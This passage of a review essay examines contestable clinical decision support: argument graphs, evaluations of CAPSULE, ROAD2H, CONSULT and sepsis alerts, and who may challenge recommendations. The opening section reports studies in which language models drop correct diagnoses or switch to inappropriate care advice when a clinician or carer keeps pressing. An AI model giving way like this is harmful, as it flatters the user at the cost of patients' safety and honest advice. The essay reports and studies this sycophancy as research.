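A good colleague would score high in the first column and low in the second. Models that accepted correction more readily also tended to accept error more readily. GPT-4o abandoned a correct diagnosis in 78.5% of runs even when no expert would have considered the alternative. Explaining the alternative had no consistent effect. GPT-5 gave up a correct diagnosis more often when the clinician gave an explanation (45.7%, against 16.5% for a bare assertion), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often (42.9% against 73.9%).

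Newer models have replaced most of these, but the problem remains. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, studied family carers and pet owners. They wrote 450 cases from clinical guidance, 150 each about older adults, children and animals. A simulated carer asked for advice over as many as five turns, either neutrally or while pressing for a worse course of action. The table covers the cases in which a model's first answer to the neutral question was appropriate, and gives the percentage in which its advice had become inappropriate by the fifth turn:

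| Model | Neutral carer | Carer who wants the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9 | 33.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8 | 74.9 |

The clinical facts were the same in both columns, so the carer had given the model no medical reason to change its advice. The largest jump came after a single follow-up message. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 7.1% to 42.0%.

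These percentages probably overstate the problem. A third of the cases are veterinary, the simulated carers never stop pressing, and another language model judged the answers. Two medical trainees checked 60 of the conversations about people. In a matched subset, the judging model's ratings showed that pressure increased inappropriate advice by 46.7 percentage points. The trainees' ratings showed smaller increases of 20.0 and 16.7 points, which would still be alarming in a clinic.

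Mishra and colleagues also compared requests from patients with the same requests from an adult child, in 112 of the cases about older adults. The models gave way about equally often to both. When a carer pressed for worse care, the models seldom asked what the patient wanted or suggested finding out. They did so in 12.6% of the answers where the advice first became inappropriate and 17.5% of the final answers where it stayed appropriate. Instructing the model to put the patient's care first helped somewhat. In the children's cases with the most demanding carers, it reduced the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 gave way from 56.7% to 42.1%.

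Asking a model to check its answer does not replace giving it evidence. Di Palma and colleagues cite a test in which ten models were asked "Are you sure?" without being given new information. Their diagnoses became less accurate overall because they changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

### What a solver stops, and what gets past it

A solver recalculates when the graph changes, and the same graph always gives the same result, regardless of a user's tone or persistence. Freedman and colleagues contrast this with prompting, where a user who disputes an answer has no guarantee that the model will correct it. If the wife repeats that she dislikes the inhaler, A stays at 0.51 until somebody adds an argument or changes a score.

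Persistence can still lower A's score despite this protection. If she enters the palpitations three times as separate arguments and nobody answers them, DF-QuAD counts all three and A falls to 0.38, unless the program merges duplicates. Persistence can also affect the score if a language model converts her words into arguments and scores them. If her insistence leads the model to give E 0.8 instead of 0.5, A drops to 0.49, even with the doctor's answer in place and the solver's arithmetic correct. Both of the 2026 studies tested language models without a solver, so they don't show how often this would happen. A hospital could test for it by submitting the same objection politely and angrily and comparing the scores.

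A solver also can't detect a false premise. If the doctor has misremembered, and the palpitations began two days *after* the man started the inhaler, F is false, but the solver still cuts E to 0.2 and brings the recommendation back to 0.51. Because F is written down as a claim about the order of two events, though, someone can check it. The pharmacy should have a record of when the man collected his inhaler, and his wife may well remember the first night he complained about his heart.

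## What has been tested with clinicians and patients

The inhaler case is an illustration, so the man, his wife and the doctor behave as the example requires. Real patients and doctors may never open the list of reasons, or a doctor may read it carefully and still prescribe what they already had in mind.

Researchers who test these systems on people have measured different things. Agreement is how often clinicians accept the system's output, and comprehension is whether they can tell what the output is based on. Decision quality is whether they choose better with the system than without it. Contestability depends on how often the system changes its recommendation after a correct objection and how often it keeps it after a mistaken one. High agreement doesn't imply good results on the other measures, since a doctor might accept the beta-agonist because he prescribes it to everyone with mild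 COPD.

### CAPSULE

CAPSULE was a prescribing aid that John Fox's laboratory helped to build in the 1990s. It suggested drugs and could give its reasons for each, for example that a drug was generic and in the national formulary but relatively expensive. Walton, Gierl and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases*, tested it on 42 general practitioners in the Oxford area. (The lead author is Robert Walton, not the Douglas Walton of the argumentation schemes.)

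The researchers based their cases on patients who had visited one health centre on a single morning in May 1994. Each doctor prescribed for 36 cases, 12 at each of three levels of help. The figures are medians, and the score measures how closely a prescription matched the advice of five experts:

| What the screen offered | Cases where the doctor overlooked a cheaper, equally effective drug | Score out of 8 |
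|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical list of drugs | 50% | 6.0 |
| Short list, best drug first | 36% | 6.8 |
| The same short list, with reasons available | 35% | 6.7 |

The short list clearly helped, but adding the reasons made no measurable difference. Seventeen of the 42 doctors never looked at the reasons, although doing so took only one keystroke. Of the 41 doctors interviewed, 22 said the system helped them choose a treatment, but only five found the explanations helpful. In the pilot study, however, doctors did better when they had the reasons. They overlooked a cheaper drug in 31% of cases with the alphabetical list, 20% with the short list and 12% with the reasons.

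A design mistake weakens the comparison between the two short lists. Each set of cases should have appeared equally often at each level of help, but two-thirds of the cases with reasons came from one set. Walton and colleagues concluded after further analysis that the imbalance hadn't biased the outcome.

The result is also a poor guide to whether reasons help people catch mistakes. The program reproduced the experts' choices exactly, and the researchers scored the doctors against those same experts, so a doctor could get full marks for the choice of drug by taking whatever was at the top of the list. Judged against the experts, the program made no mistakes for the doctors to catch. The study measured agreement with experts, which is a reasonable stand-in for decision quality in routine prescribing.

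An incidental finding supports the idea that patients and carers can add useful information. Walton and colleagues could not accurately reproduce the experts' decisions without knowing which drug the patient preferred and how well it had worked before, and general practitioners' computers recorded neither.

### Breast clinics and team meetings

Nine years later, Fox's group tested a system that showed its reasons. Patkar, Hurt and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*, studied 24 breast clinicians from hospitals in south-east England. The system, written in PROforma, covered four decisions about a woman with symptoms of possible breast cancer: her genetic risk, which scans to order, which kind of biopsy to do, and whether to refer, follow up or discharge her. It marked recommended options with green ticks and the others with red crosses, and listed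 the reasons for and against each.

Every clinician took five simulated patients through all four decisions with this help and five without it, which made 120 "patient journeys" of each kind:

| Journeys with at least one | Without support | With support |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the guidelines | 60 | 16 |
| Departure that could have harmed the patient | 16 | 1 |
| Potentially harmful departure after which the patient went home | 10 | 1 |

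One potentially harmful departure is failing to take a biopsy when the clinician can feel an abnormality but the scans look normal. These effects are large and important, and they are the best evidence in this section that software built on arguments can improve decisions.

The clinicians saw the ticks, crosses and reasons together, so these results are not evidence that the arguments caused the effect. The clinicians may have followed the ticks and ignored the rest. CAPSULE's results make that fairly plausible, since its doctors improved with an ordered list and did not improve further when given reasons.

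The scoring has the same limitation. The researchers judged clinicians against an expert panel. The system, which used 125 arguments and facts drawn from guidelines, matched that panel on every decision in all 15 test cases. Clinicians could overrule the system, but doing so was therefore always scored as wrong.

The clinicians mostly liked the system. Before the study, 16 were undecided about whether computer support would benefit patients, and after trying the system, ten of them agreed that it would. The ten cases took 37 minutes on average, but Patkar and colleagues don't give separate times for the cases with and without support. They call their results indicative, pending a full randomised trial.

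Teams often make decisions about cancer patients in multidisciplinary meetings. In *Using computerised decision support to improve compliance of cancer multidisciplinary meetings*, Patkar, Acosta and colleagues (2012) describe these meetings as overburdened with competing agendas and present MATE, a system they developed for them. *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* describes MATE when it was on trial at the Royal Free hospital in London, and explains that advanced systems of this kind can take a patient's other illnesses into account and link their suggestions to the evidence.

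A meeting like this would be a good place to study challenges, because several specialists see the same recommendation and at least one may know why it is wrong for the patient. But the paper's title gives the aim as compliance with guidance. A team that departs from a guideline because the patient has refused chemotherapy is not complying with it, yet in a study of challenges that departure would have to count as a success.

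### ROAD2H in Serbia

The ROAD2H evaluation is closer to the inhaler case, because the man's clinical details come from it. Domínguez and colleagues planned to test the system in a working COPD clinic, but the pandemic delayed them by a year and kept them away from real patients. Instead, two doctors on the team wrote 20 cases, and five lung specialists at a hospital in Belgrade each worked through all 20. The team recovered 99 of the 100 records from the computer logs.

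In the first stage of each case, the specialist entered the patient's symptom scores and other details, and the system assigned a severity group and suggested treatments, ranked from most to least suitable. In the second stage, the specialist ticked one or more treatments, and the system checked them against the patient's other illnesses and proposed one or more care plans.

| Output | What the specialists did | Share of records |
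|---|---|---|
| Severity group | Agreed with it | 97% |
| Ordered list of treatments | Chose the first | 31.3% |
| | Chose the second | 33.3% |
| | Chose the third | 24.2% |
| | Chose the fourth | 9.1% |
| | Rejected them all | 2% |
| Care plans | Found at least one suitable as it stood | 71.7% |
| | Found one suitable after removing two mistranslated items | 27.3% |
| | Rejected them all | 1% |

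The 97% figure is the least informative here because the severity group comes from applying GOLD's published rules to the symptom scores and the number of exacerbations, without using the solver. When the specialists disagreed, the stored data didn't match the written case.

The last three rows cover the part that uses argumentation. Adding the first two gives 99% acceptance, though the paper's abstract gives 98%. This is a low bar, because a specialist needed to find only one of the offered plans acceptable. The result shows that the system rarely left these doctors without a usable option, but not that it improved their choices, since nobody treated the same cases without it.

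The 27.3% is notable because removing the mistranslated items is the closest the study comes to a successful correction. But the results don't include how often those two items were left in a plan. The doctors would have caught nearly all of them if they appeared in 30 plans, but missed more than half if they appeared in 60.

The specialists could also have added items from one plan to another. None of them did.

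### Choosing the plan at the top

In 72% of cases, the specialists preferred the plan at the top of an unordered list. This could mean that they took the first acceptable plan without comparing it with the others. If so, the alternatives the solver found did not help them.

But if the doctors were simply choosing whatever was on top, they should have done so at the previous stage too. The treatments there were listed in order of suitability, and the doctors chose the first one less than a third of the time.

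It seems more likely that the doctors had already made up their minds. If the top plan usually contained the drug the doctor had ticked, as it did in the published example, then a doctor who chose that plan was keeping the drug after the system had found a conflict. The doctor may have judged the risk to the heart to be small, or may never have read the warning. In the example, the warning appeared as an explanation in a plan without a beta-agonist, and the doctor had to click a button to see the reasoning behind a plan. The paper doesn't report how often anyone clicked it.

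Some of the 72% may not reflect a choice, because the system proposed "one or more" plans for each case, and a doctor who accepts the only plan shown necessarily accepts the top one. To learn anything about how doctors deliberate, the researchers would need to exclude the single-plan cases, shuffle the order of the plans in the rest, and record whether the doctor changed drugs after seeing a conflict.

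### Sixty-five altered cases

The study's most suggestive result was unplanned. In 65 of the 99 records, the data in the system differed from the written case. Domínguez and colleagues infer that the specialists, who made many of these changes during the session, were challenging the system with their own cases.

This would be encouraging, because changing a symptom score and watching the advice change is one of the simplest ways to find out what a recommendation depends on. But Heliant's version of the software required the doctors to type in much of the data, so some of the differences could be data-entry errors. Even where a change was deliberate, nobody can judge whether the system responded correctly without knowing what the doctor was testing. The changes also mean that the five specialists were often not assessing the same patient, so their answers can't show how far they agreed.

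In interviews afterwards, all five said that the system offered a wide range of treatments, and none named an unhelpful feature. Their complaints were mostly about missing data and having to enter the same details twice. One specialist also said the system should make clear whether its information about beta-agonists referred to the short-acting or long-acting kind. This objection belongs in the argument graph because it challenges whether the rule applies, much like the doctor's point in the inhaler case that the rhythm warning concerns high doses. But the specialist raised it with an interviewer, and the system had no way to receive it.

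The interview extracts don't test whether the specialists understood the reasoning. One specialist thought the system would suit doctors with little experience, but the study included no such doctors and no patients. The evaluation also left out patients' preferences and the clinician's goals. The sample was effectively smaller than 99 records, because one specialist who always chose the top plan out of habit would account for about a fifth of them.

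### A week with CONSULT

CONSULT is meant for stroke patients, but Kökciyan and colleagues piloted it on six healthy volunteers. For seven days, the volunteers measured their blood pressure, heart rate and heart rhythm at home and recorded other information, such as their mood. Each used a dashboard alone for half the time and with a chatbot for the other half. If someone's blood pressure was too high, the system displayed an alert and, on chatbot days, started a conversation about it.

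The pilot tested usability, which was a sensible first step. It showed that people could use the system for a week and would answer the chatbot when it contacted them. The volunteers weren't managing an illness and had no treatment to disagree with. A healthcare professional checked the recommendations and explanations for correctness, but was on the project team, so the check isn't independent evidence. Kökciyan and colleagues had ethical approval for two further studies, one with stroke patients and one in which a panel of general practitioners would assess the advice.

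The volunteers' main complaint about the chatbot was that the conversation felt unnatural compared with talking to their own doctor, probably because it only let them choose from fixed options. EQRbot was partly a response to that complaint. Its developers, Castagna and colleagues, compared the two bots on five features and concluded that EQRbot was better on four, including free typing and a more familiar messaging app.

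No patient took part in that comparison. A person who can type anything may well find the conversation more natural, but may also get more frustrated when the bot matches the wrong words and gives an irrelevant answer. Castagna and colleagues also give a proof that the bot can deliver all the information a user requests. The proof assumes the system already stores every explanation the patient might want, and only a study with patients could test that assumption.

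They planned a two-week study of this kind. It would record how often patients started a conversation, how long they talked and what they asked most, with interviews before and after to compare their experience with their expectations. They were also concerned that patients might lose trust in a bot that keeps telling them to contact a doctor, and then ignore the message when it mattered. The study would show what patients want to ask, which would be useful to anyone writing critical questions, but it would not measure whether patients understood the answers.

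### How people judge conflicting arguments

Other studies test, outside medicine, whether people judge arguments as the formal theories predict. This matters for explanation because if a solver accepts an argument that most people would reject, a faithful explanation of its reasoning may seem wrong to them.

Guillaume and colleagues gave 130 students at the University of Luxembourg short sets of conflicting arguments on subjects such as whether a protein is an enzyme. The students drew arrows to show which arguments attacked which, then marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. They answered each task alone, discussed their answers in groups of three to five, and answered alone again.

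Working alone, they drew 64% of the attacks that the theory predicted, and after discussion they drew 80%. They were less likely to see attacks that weren't there, and discussion made little difference to that. This suggests that a care partner who reads a set of arguments alone may miss about a third of the conflicts between them, and that going through it with a nurse would help. A system that draws the attacks correctly would also help.

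In the simplest set, C attacks B and B attacks A, as at the start of the inhaler case. Most students accepted A and C and rejected B, as every theory in the study predicts.

The theories give different results for harder sets of arguments. One of these sets has the same structure as the earlier example, where both preferred extensions include inhaler training and the grounded extension leaves it out. In the students' version, most students agreed with the preferred extensions.

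The hardest set was like having three inhalers in a circle, where there is a reason to choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. None of the three can defend itself, so the grounded and preferred approaches both leave everything undecided, including the training. A less common approach called CF2 considers the inhalers one at a time, finds that the man needs training whichever he gets, and accepts the training. The table gives the percentage of individual judgements that each approach predicted across all the sets, where guessing would score 33%:

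| Approach | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 44.4 | 49.2 |
| Preferred | 57.8 | 68.0 |
| CF2 | 59.6 | 72.4 |

The grounded extension, which CONSULT uses, was the worst match. People seem to want a conclusion that holds whichever way a tie is broken, and a system that leaves it out will probably look evasive to them. This is another reason to report what all the preferred extensions have in common.

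There is much less evidence favouring CF2 over the preferred approach. It comes from 25 students who judged two arguments in a single set. After discussion, 28 of their 50 judgements matched CF2, six matched the preferred approach and 16 matched neither.

Choosing a solver only because it agrees with students would also be a mistake. When the arguments are about a drug's safety, a cautious answer may be right even if most people find it unsatisfying. Guillaume and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agreement after discussion may be conformity.

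CF2 predicted 72.4% of the students' final judgements when the researchers applied it to the graph they had intended, but only 63.6% when they applied it to the graph each student had drawn. This is the study's most awkward finding for designers of argument graphs, because students who reasoned from their own arrows should have been easier to predict from those arrows. The students may have judged the arguments from the text and paid little attention to the diagram, and a doctor looking at a dispute tree might do the same.

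None of these arguments was about a patient, and the students had no stake in the answers. Each set also had at most five arguments and no numerical scores, so the results don't show whether anyone can follow a QBAF.

### How the reasons appear on the screen

The medical systems presented their reasons in very different ways. CAPSULE showed them only when the user pressed a key, while the breast cancer system displayed them beside each option. ROAD2H built them from coded terms instead of full sentences, because coded terms are easier to translate. CONSULT delivered them through a chatbot. None of these evaluations compared two ways of presenting the same reasons, so they don't show which one people understand best.

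Walton and colleagues cite earlier evidence to suggest that doctors would find advice more convincing if the explanation appeared with it. This may explain some of the difference between CAPSULE and the breast cancer system. But doctors don't necessarily understand a more convincing explanation better, and its persuasiveness is a disadvantage when the advice is wrong. The Evaluative AI experiments are more relevant to understanding, though their results were mixed.

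A simple way to test whether people understand an explanation would be to ask them what would change the recommendation. Asking whether the explanation was clear would not test their understanding. In the inhaler case, a doctor who has understood the graph should be able to say that his point about high doses would stand again if the palpitations were withdrawn from it.

### Counting correct and mistaken challenges

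The evaluations of CAPSULE, ROAD2H, CONSULT, ArgEval and the 2006 breast cancer system don't report how many correct challenges the system accepted, how many mistaken ones it refused, or how long each challenge took. In the ArgEval tests, the corrections came from the system's own researchers. Lopez and colleagues counted both kinds of challenge, but they tested language models without a solver and used a simulated clinician to make the objections.

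Both counts are necessary, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a system advises on 100 patients and people object to 60% of its wrong recommendations and 40% of its right ones. In one hospital, every objection changes the advice. In another, somebody reviews each objection, accepting 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the mistaken ones. Suppose also that accepting a correct objection always leads to the right advice, and accepting a mistaken one always leads to the wrong advice:

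| Patients who end up with the right advice | System is wrong for 50 of 100 | System is wrong for 10 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can object | 50 | 90 |
| Every objection changes the advice | 60 | 60 |
| Somebody reviews each objection | 70 | 88 |

Accepting objections uncritically improves results when the system is poor but does a lot of damage when it is good. Even careful review of objections to a good system leaves patients slightly worse off than having no objections at all. The outcome depends heavily on how often people object to good advice, and 40% may be far too high. The studies above don't show whether it is, because the system was right every time in the two that scored people's decisions.

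A better study would plant errors in some of the recommendations, such as a mistyped symptom score or a missing report of palpitations. Doctors, patients and carers would then use the system without knowing which recommendations contained them. The 65 altered records from Serbia suggest that doctors would readily take part.

The researchers would also have to measure how long challenges take. Walton and colleagues found that doctors prescribed faster with CAPSULE, but accepting the top drug on a list takes less time than disputing it.

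## Obstacles to use at the bedside

The lung specialists who tried ROAD2H worked through written cases, with no patients waiting. In a real clinic, staff have to find time to contest software's recommendations alongside all their other work, including using other software.

### Alerts and reading time

Many hospital programs already interrupt staff more often than staff can usefully respond. Liu (2026), in *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software*, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a score that hundreds of American hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it at an academic medical centre, it raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. The manufacturer has since replaced it with a more accurate model, but the new one also produces many alerts, few of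 which are correct.

If the arguments for each alert took a hypothetical two minutes to read, an 18% alert rate would mean six hours of reading for every 1,000 patients. Staff who can't keep up will dismiss alerts unread. Liu points out that this makes overrides hard to interpret, because a doctor who had a good reason to reject the advice looks the same in the log as one who never read it.

Argumentation could reduce the number of alerts. Domínguez and colleagues mention the confusion that contradictory alerts cause. For the man with COPD, one program might recommend the beta-agonist while another warns about his heart. A solver could combine the two and return a single result. But the ROAD2H study didn't measure whether this saved time, and Vasileiou and colleagues list as an open question whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than working alone.

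Hiding the arguments until someone requests them saves time, but the CAPSULE study found that many people never request them. A better design might identify the missing fact that would change the recommendation and display a question about it. For example, the screen could show a question about whether the patient has had palpitations, and show the arguments only if the answer is yes.

### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

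Clinicians who read the advice may follow only part of it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians make decisions about sepsis with a program called the AI Clinician, which sorts patients into 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each clinician thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients drawn from real records. They received no advice for the first patient, a plain recommendation for the second, a feature-importance chart for the third and a ranked list of alternatives for the fourth. The researchers chose moments when the AI disagreed with what clinicians usually did.

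| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It never affected their decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They accepted some parts and rejected or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | They followed it when unsure and otherwise decided for themselves |
| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

In a study by Sivaraman and colleagues, clinicians rated the AI more useful when they saw the feature chart, but they didn't follow it more often. Their choices matched its advice on both treatments about 42% of the time, however it was presented, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen the advice. They also rated cases about one point harder on average, on a seven-point scale, when they saw the list of alternatives than when they had no AI. The list always came last, so tiredness may account for some of this. The researchers think the explanations gave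 people more to consider. One doctor expected the advice to depend on a pressure reading, found that it depended on a blood test, and spent effort trying to guess why. A structured argument would have included the connection, but it would also have added to what the doctor had to read.

Negotiating over a recommendation is close to what structured argumentation is for, since a clinician who gives the fluid but delays the vasopressor is disputing only one part of it. A graph can support this only if its author enters the parts as separate claims. If the only claim is "give the beta-agonist", a doctor has no way to answer "yes to the inhaler, but after an ECG". ROAD2H's guideline format can't handle doses and can't yet represent timing. Adding claims about doses and timing would make the graph more useful but longer.

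Accepting only part of the AI's advice also carries a risk. Clinicians who saw the advice departed from the senior doctors' usual choice in 36 decisions, only six of which fully matched the AI. In the other 30, the patient would have received a combination that neither the senior doctors nor the AI had favoured. A solver could at least check such a combination for conflicts before anyone acts on it.

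### Facts that never reach the computer

Eleven of the 24 clinicians said, without being asked, that they wanted to examine the patient. For example, they would raise the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded, or use ultrasound. They trusted these findings more than any information the AI had.

A fact noticed at the bedside can reverse the right course of action. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a nurse named Hart, who was told to give a woman intravenous fluids after an AI system flagged possible sepsis. He noticed a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that her kidneys couldn't handle the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. He refused, and a doctor who overheard them stepped in. Hart had a sound argument against applying the protocol to this patient, but he could make it only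 by quarrelling with a senior colleague.

Software can at least use what the record contains. ROAD2H does this with two standards. FHIR is a format for exchanging health data, and CDS Hooks lets a record system call outside software at a particular point in a consultation. When the specialist presses a button, the record system sends a request (the "hook") and gets back a "card" with the advice. The request for a severity group contains the symptom scores, and the later request for care plans includes the patient's date of birth, smoking status, vaccinations and other illnesses.

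The list of other illnesses is optional, so if the man's heart disease is missing from his record, the request still goes through and nothing triggers the solver's warning about heart rhythm. The program checks the list only for kidney and cardiovascular disease, so an entry for palpitations might have no effect. One remedy is to make "he has no heart disease" an explicit assumption, shown on the screen where his wife could correct it.

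The standards were supposed to save specialists from entering data by hand, but Heliant, which supplied the record system, made them fill in a form because it considered automatic collection less transparent and not interactive enough. The specialists' complaints about double entry were fair, but the form also let them change a score and see the effect. If the record system filled in the form and showed the source and date beside each value, specialists would be spared the typing and could still make corrections.

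Someone also has to enter the facts into the record in a form that software can read. 4S's *Rethinking Care*, a conference report, summarises research on Apotti, a Finnish record system that adds to nurses' workload by requiring them to document care in structured fields. An argument system that needed more coded facts would increase that workload further. A language model could extract the facts from ordinary notes, but someone would have to check for mistakes like the one about the tumour in the thalamus.

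### Keeping the rules current

When a guideline changes, software based on it may need more than reworded recommendations. ROAD2H has separate treatment lists for four groups of COPD patients, A to D, but GOLD's 2023 edition merged groups C and D into a new group, E. To follow that edition, the team would have to rewrite the rule that assigns patients to groups, replace at least two of the lists, and revise any changed recommendations and retranslate them into Serbian. The program would find many of the new conflicts between recommendations itself, because it detects them from the coded actions and effects.

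A hospital's corrections can be lost when the guideline is updated. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, the researchers corrected two treatments after looking at one patient, and the results improved across the whole test set. If a hospital did the same and then had a language model write new arguments from the next edition of the guideline, the old arguments and their scores would disappear, and the corrections with them. The hospital should therefore store each correction with the reason for it and the case that prompted it. After an update, staff could rerun those cases to check whether the old mistakes had returned.

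An update also affects people who have already received advice. When the Epic Sepsis Model's manufacturer replaced it, hospitals had to test the new model on their own patients, choose new alert thresholds and reconsider what the old scores in their records meant. If GOLD strengthened its caution about beta-agonists, the man with COPD would still be using the inhaler he got under the old rule. With stored arguments, the hospital could search for every patient whose recommendation depended on that rule, whereas a black-box model's records would show only who had received the drug.

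### Who may change what

The graph may never include the wife's report of palpitations if only doctors can edit it, but letting anyone edit anything would allow a worried relative to change a dosing rule.

One way to reduce the danger is to let people try out a change without acting on it. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a system for labelling an organisation's data, in which several AI agents argue about the right label. A human reviewer can accept, reject, modify or add arguments, and the system recalculates after each change. It records every intervention and commits no decision until the review ends. In the inhaler case, the wife could enter the palpitations and see a provisional result, but the prescription would stay the same until the doctor had looked at that result.

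Some rules should be harder to change than others. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, distinguish hard constraints, such as mandatory clinical requirements, from soft ones, such as advice in an optional handbook. In their case studies from education, health care and finance, experts could change only the organisation's own rules, such as its procedures. The formal model therefore keeps laws, technical limits and professional norms fixed. That seems too strict for medicine, because the rule a doctor wants to dispute is often a professional norm. Xu and colleagues also say elsewhere that such norms should develop through expert review.

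Here is one way a hospital could divide the rights:

| Person | Can change at once, for this patient | Can propose | Who reviews the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | His symptoms and how much each outcome matters to him | That a fact or rule is wrong | His nurse or doctor |
| Family carer | What she has seen, under her own name | The same | His nurse or doctor |
| Nurse | Measurements and observations | That a rule doesn't apply to him | A doctor |
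| Doctor | Whether a rule applies to him | A change to the rule itself | The hospital's guideline group |
| Guideline group | Nothing | A change for all patients | A specialist outside the group, after rerunning old cases |

Nobody in this scheme can delete another person's argument. A doctor who thinks the patient's wife is mistaken has to add a reply, so the next reader sees both claims. If the two sides still disagree, someone other than the prescriber should review the objection, because prescribers shouldn't judge complaints about their own decisions. A carer shouldn't enter preferences on the patient's behalf unless he has asked her to or can't speak for himself. Liu makes a similar point about patients in septic shock, who need relatives or others to raise challenges for them.

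Being allowed to edit an argument is of little use to people who don't know what to write. *Understanding contestability on the margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) found that people faced significant barriers to contesting decisions in public services, and that lawyers and charity workers often accompanied them through the process. In a hospital, a nurse or patient advocate could help the wife turn "his heart has been racing" into an objection to a particular rule. Karusala and colleagues suggest that software could also help by telling people what defences they have. When she enters the palpitations, for example, the program could show her which arguments they affect.

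Even without any help, a patient should be able to ask someone to look at the recommendation. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which is about autonomous diagnostic tools in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes that any patient or clinician should be able to request human review before an AI output takes clinical effect. It also recommends that health services check for this before they buy a system. The right to request review is much weaker than the right to edit the argument graph, but using it requires no medical knowledge.

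### Several AI agents

Newer systems divide a clinical task among several AI agents, which makes it harder to tell what to challenge. *BLUEmed* (2026), for example, looks for wrong terms in clinical notes. Two expert agents each argue whether the note contains an error and can respond to each other for up to two rounds, then a third agent judges the arguments. If the verdict is wrong, an expert may have misread the evidence, both may have made the same mistake, or the judge may have chosen the worse argument.

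Agreement between agents is also weak evidence if they all run on the same language model, because every agent shares the gaps in that model's knowledge. Like ten papers about one trial, their answers are not independent. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) examines this kind of risk.

Nguyen, Fournier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Multi-Agent Algorithmic Care Systems Demand Contestability for Trustworthy AI* that explanations are not enough for multi-agent care systems, because they don't let care partners challenge or correct the output. The two main parts of their proposed framework are structured argumentation, which gives people specific reasons to dispute, and "role-based contestation", which bases each person's ways of intervening on their role in the patient's care. The framework lets people intervene throughout the process and requires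 the system to provide ways to review, correct or override its output.

The inhaler case seems to need this combination, but the paper argues for a design, and its abstract reports no test with clinicians, patients or carers. Hard questions remain, such as what happens when a nurse and a patient's daughter enter opposite corrections, and whether a correction to one agent's argument reaches the other agents that relied on it. The paper's main claim, that explanation alone doesn't let anyone correct a system, is well supported by the example of EQRbot, where reading the answers is different from changing the advice.

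Some evidence suggests that disagreement among agents can help people find objections. *CHORAL* (2026) is a system for interpreting mental-health data that patients record over time. Agents for different areas of mental health make their own assessments, and an "orchestrator" agent produces the overall one. Clinicians rated CHORAL higher than a single agent for helping them find grounds to challenge the system's judgement (5.07 against 4.45 on average). One said the disagreement gave them "something concrete to challenge". These ratings reflect how helpful the system felt, so they don't show whether the clinicians' challenges were right.

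For challenges to work, the system should let people correct what the agents said to one another. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that interfaces keep links to the evidence and let users correct both premises and the relations between arguments. It also suggests that, instead of running a fixed number of rounds, a debate should end according to rules that suit its purpose. In the inhaler case, such a rule could keep the discussion open until someone answered the point about the palpitations.

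### Who has to answer

A hospital can accept a challenge and then do nothing with it. Liu calls the missing requirement "answerability", and divides it into five parts:

| Part | The question it settles | In the inhaler case |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Who may raise a challenge? | The man, his wife, a nurse or a doctor |
| Addressee | Who must respond? | The prescriber about his treatment, the guideline group about the rule |
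| Reason-giving | What must they provide? | An answer to the palpitations, with the evidence for it |
| Temporal trigger | What reopens the decision? | New symptoms, or similar reports from several patients |
| Revision pathway | What can change? | His record, his prescription or the shared rule |

The sepsis alerts show why it matters who is named to answer a challenge. When outside researchers found that the Epic model performed much worse than its manufacturer had reported, publishing the finding didn't oblige anyone in particular to respond by a set date. Liu also imagines a patient who develops septic shock after the system fails to raise an alert. The clinician, the hospital and the manufacturer each control part of what went wrong, so each can pass the complaint to another.

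That example also shows a gap in structured argumentation. If the system never raises an alert, there may be no recommendation or argument to attack. Liu proposes that some events reopen a decision even if no one has challenged it. A single serious case, such as septic shock with no alert, could be enough. The hospital could also reopen a decision when a measure such as the override rate crosses a limit it set in advance, or when the manufacturer changes the model.

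Hospitals can record how long clinicians take to respond to an alert. TREWS, another sepsis warning system, monitored 590,736 patients in a study across several sites. When a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms). This is an association, and clinicians may have confirmed the clearer cases sooner. Hospitals could also record how long staff take to answer a challenge. An objection to an inhaler might reasonably wait until the next day, whereas Hart's objection to the fluids needed an answer within minutes.

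Manufacturers of medical devices already have to investigate complaints and check that their corrections work. Liu objects that they have to document the results for their own quality system and its auditors, but don't have to tell the person who complained. Some corrections are also outside the manufacturer's control, such as changing the alert threshold a hospital has chosen.

Without clear rules, the clinician nearest the patient may take the blame. Kochenderfer (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, reports that supposedly autonomous systems in health care still operate under near-total human oversight, and warns that how people describe their autonomy affects who gets blamed. A doctor who signs off a recommendation can reasonably be held responsible for ignoring the palpitations if the wife reported them, but not for a condition missing from a rule that someone else encoded.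 A stored argument graph would help separate these failures because it records who supplied each premise and who replied to it.

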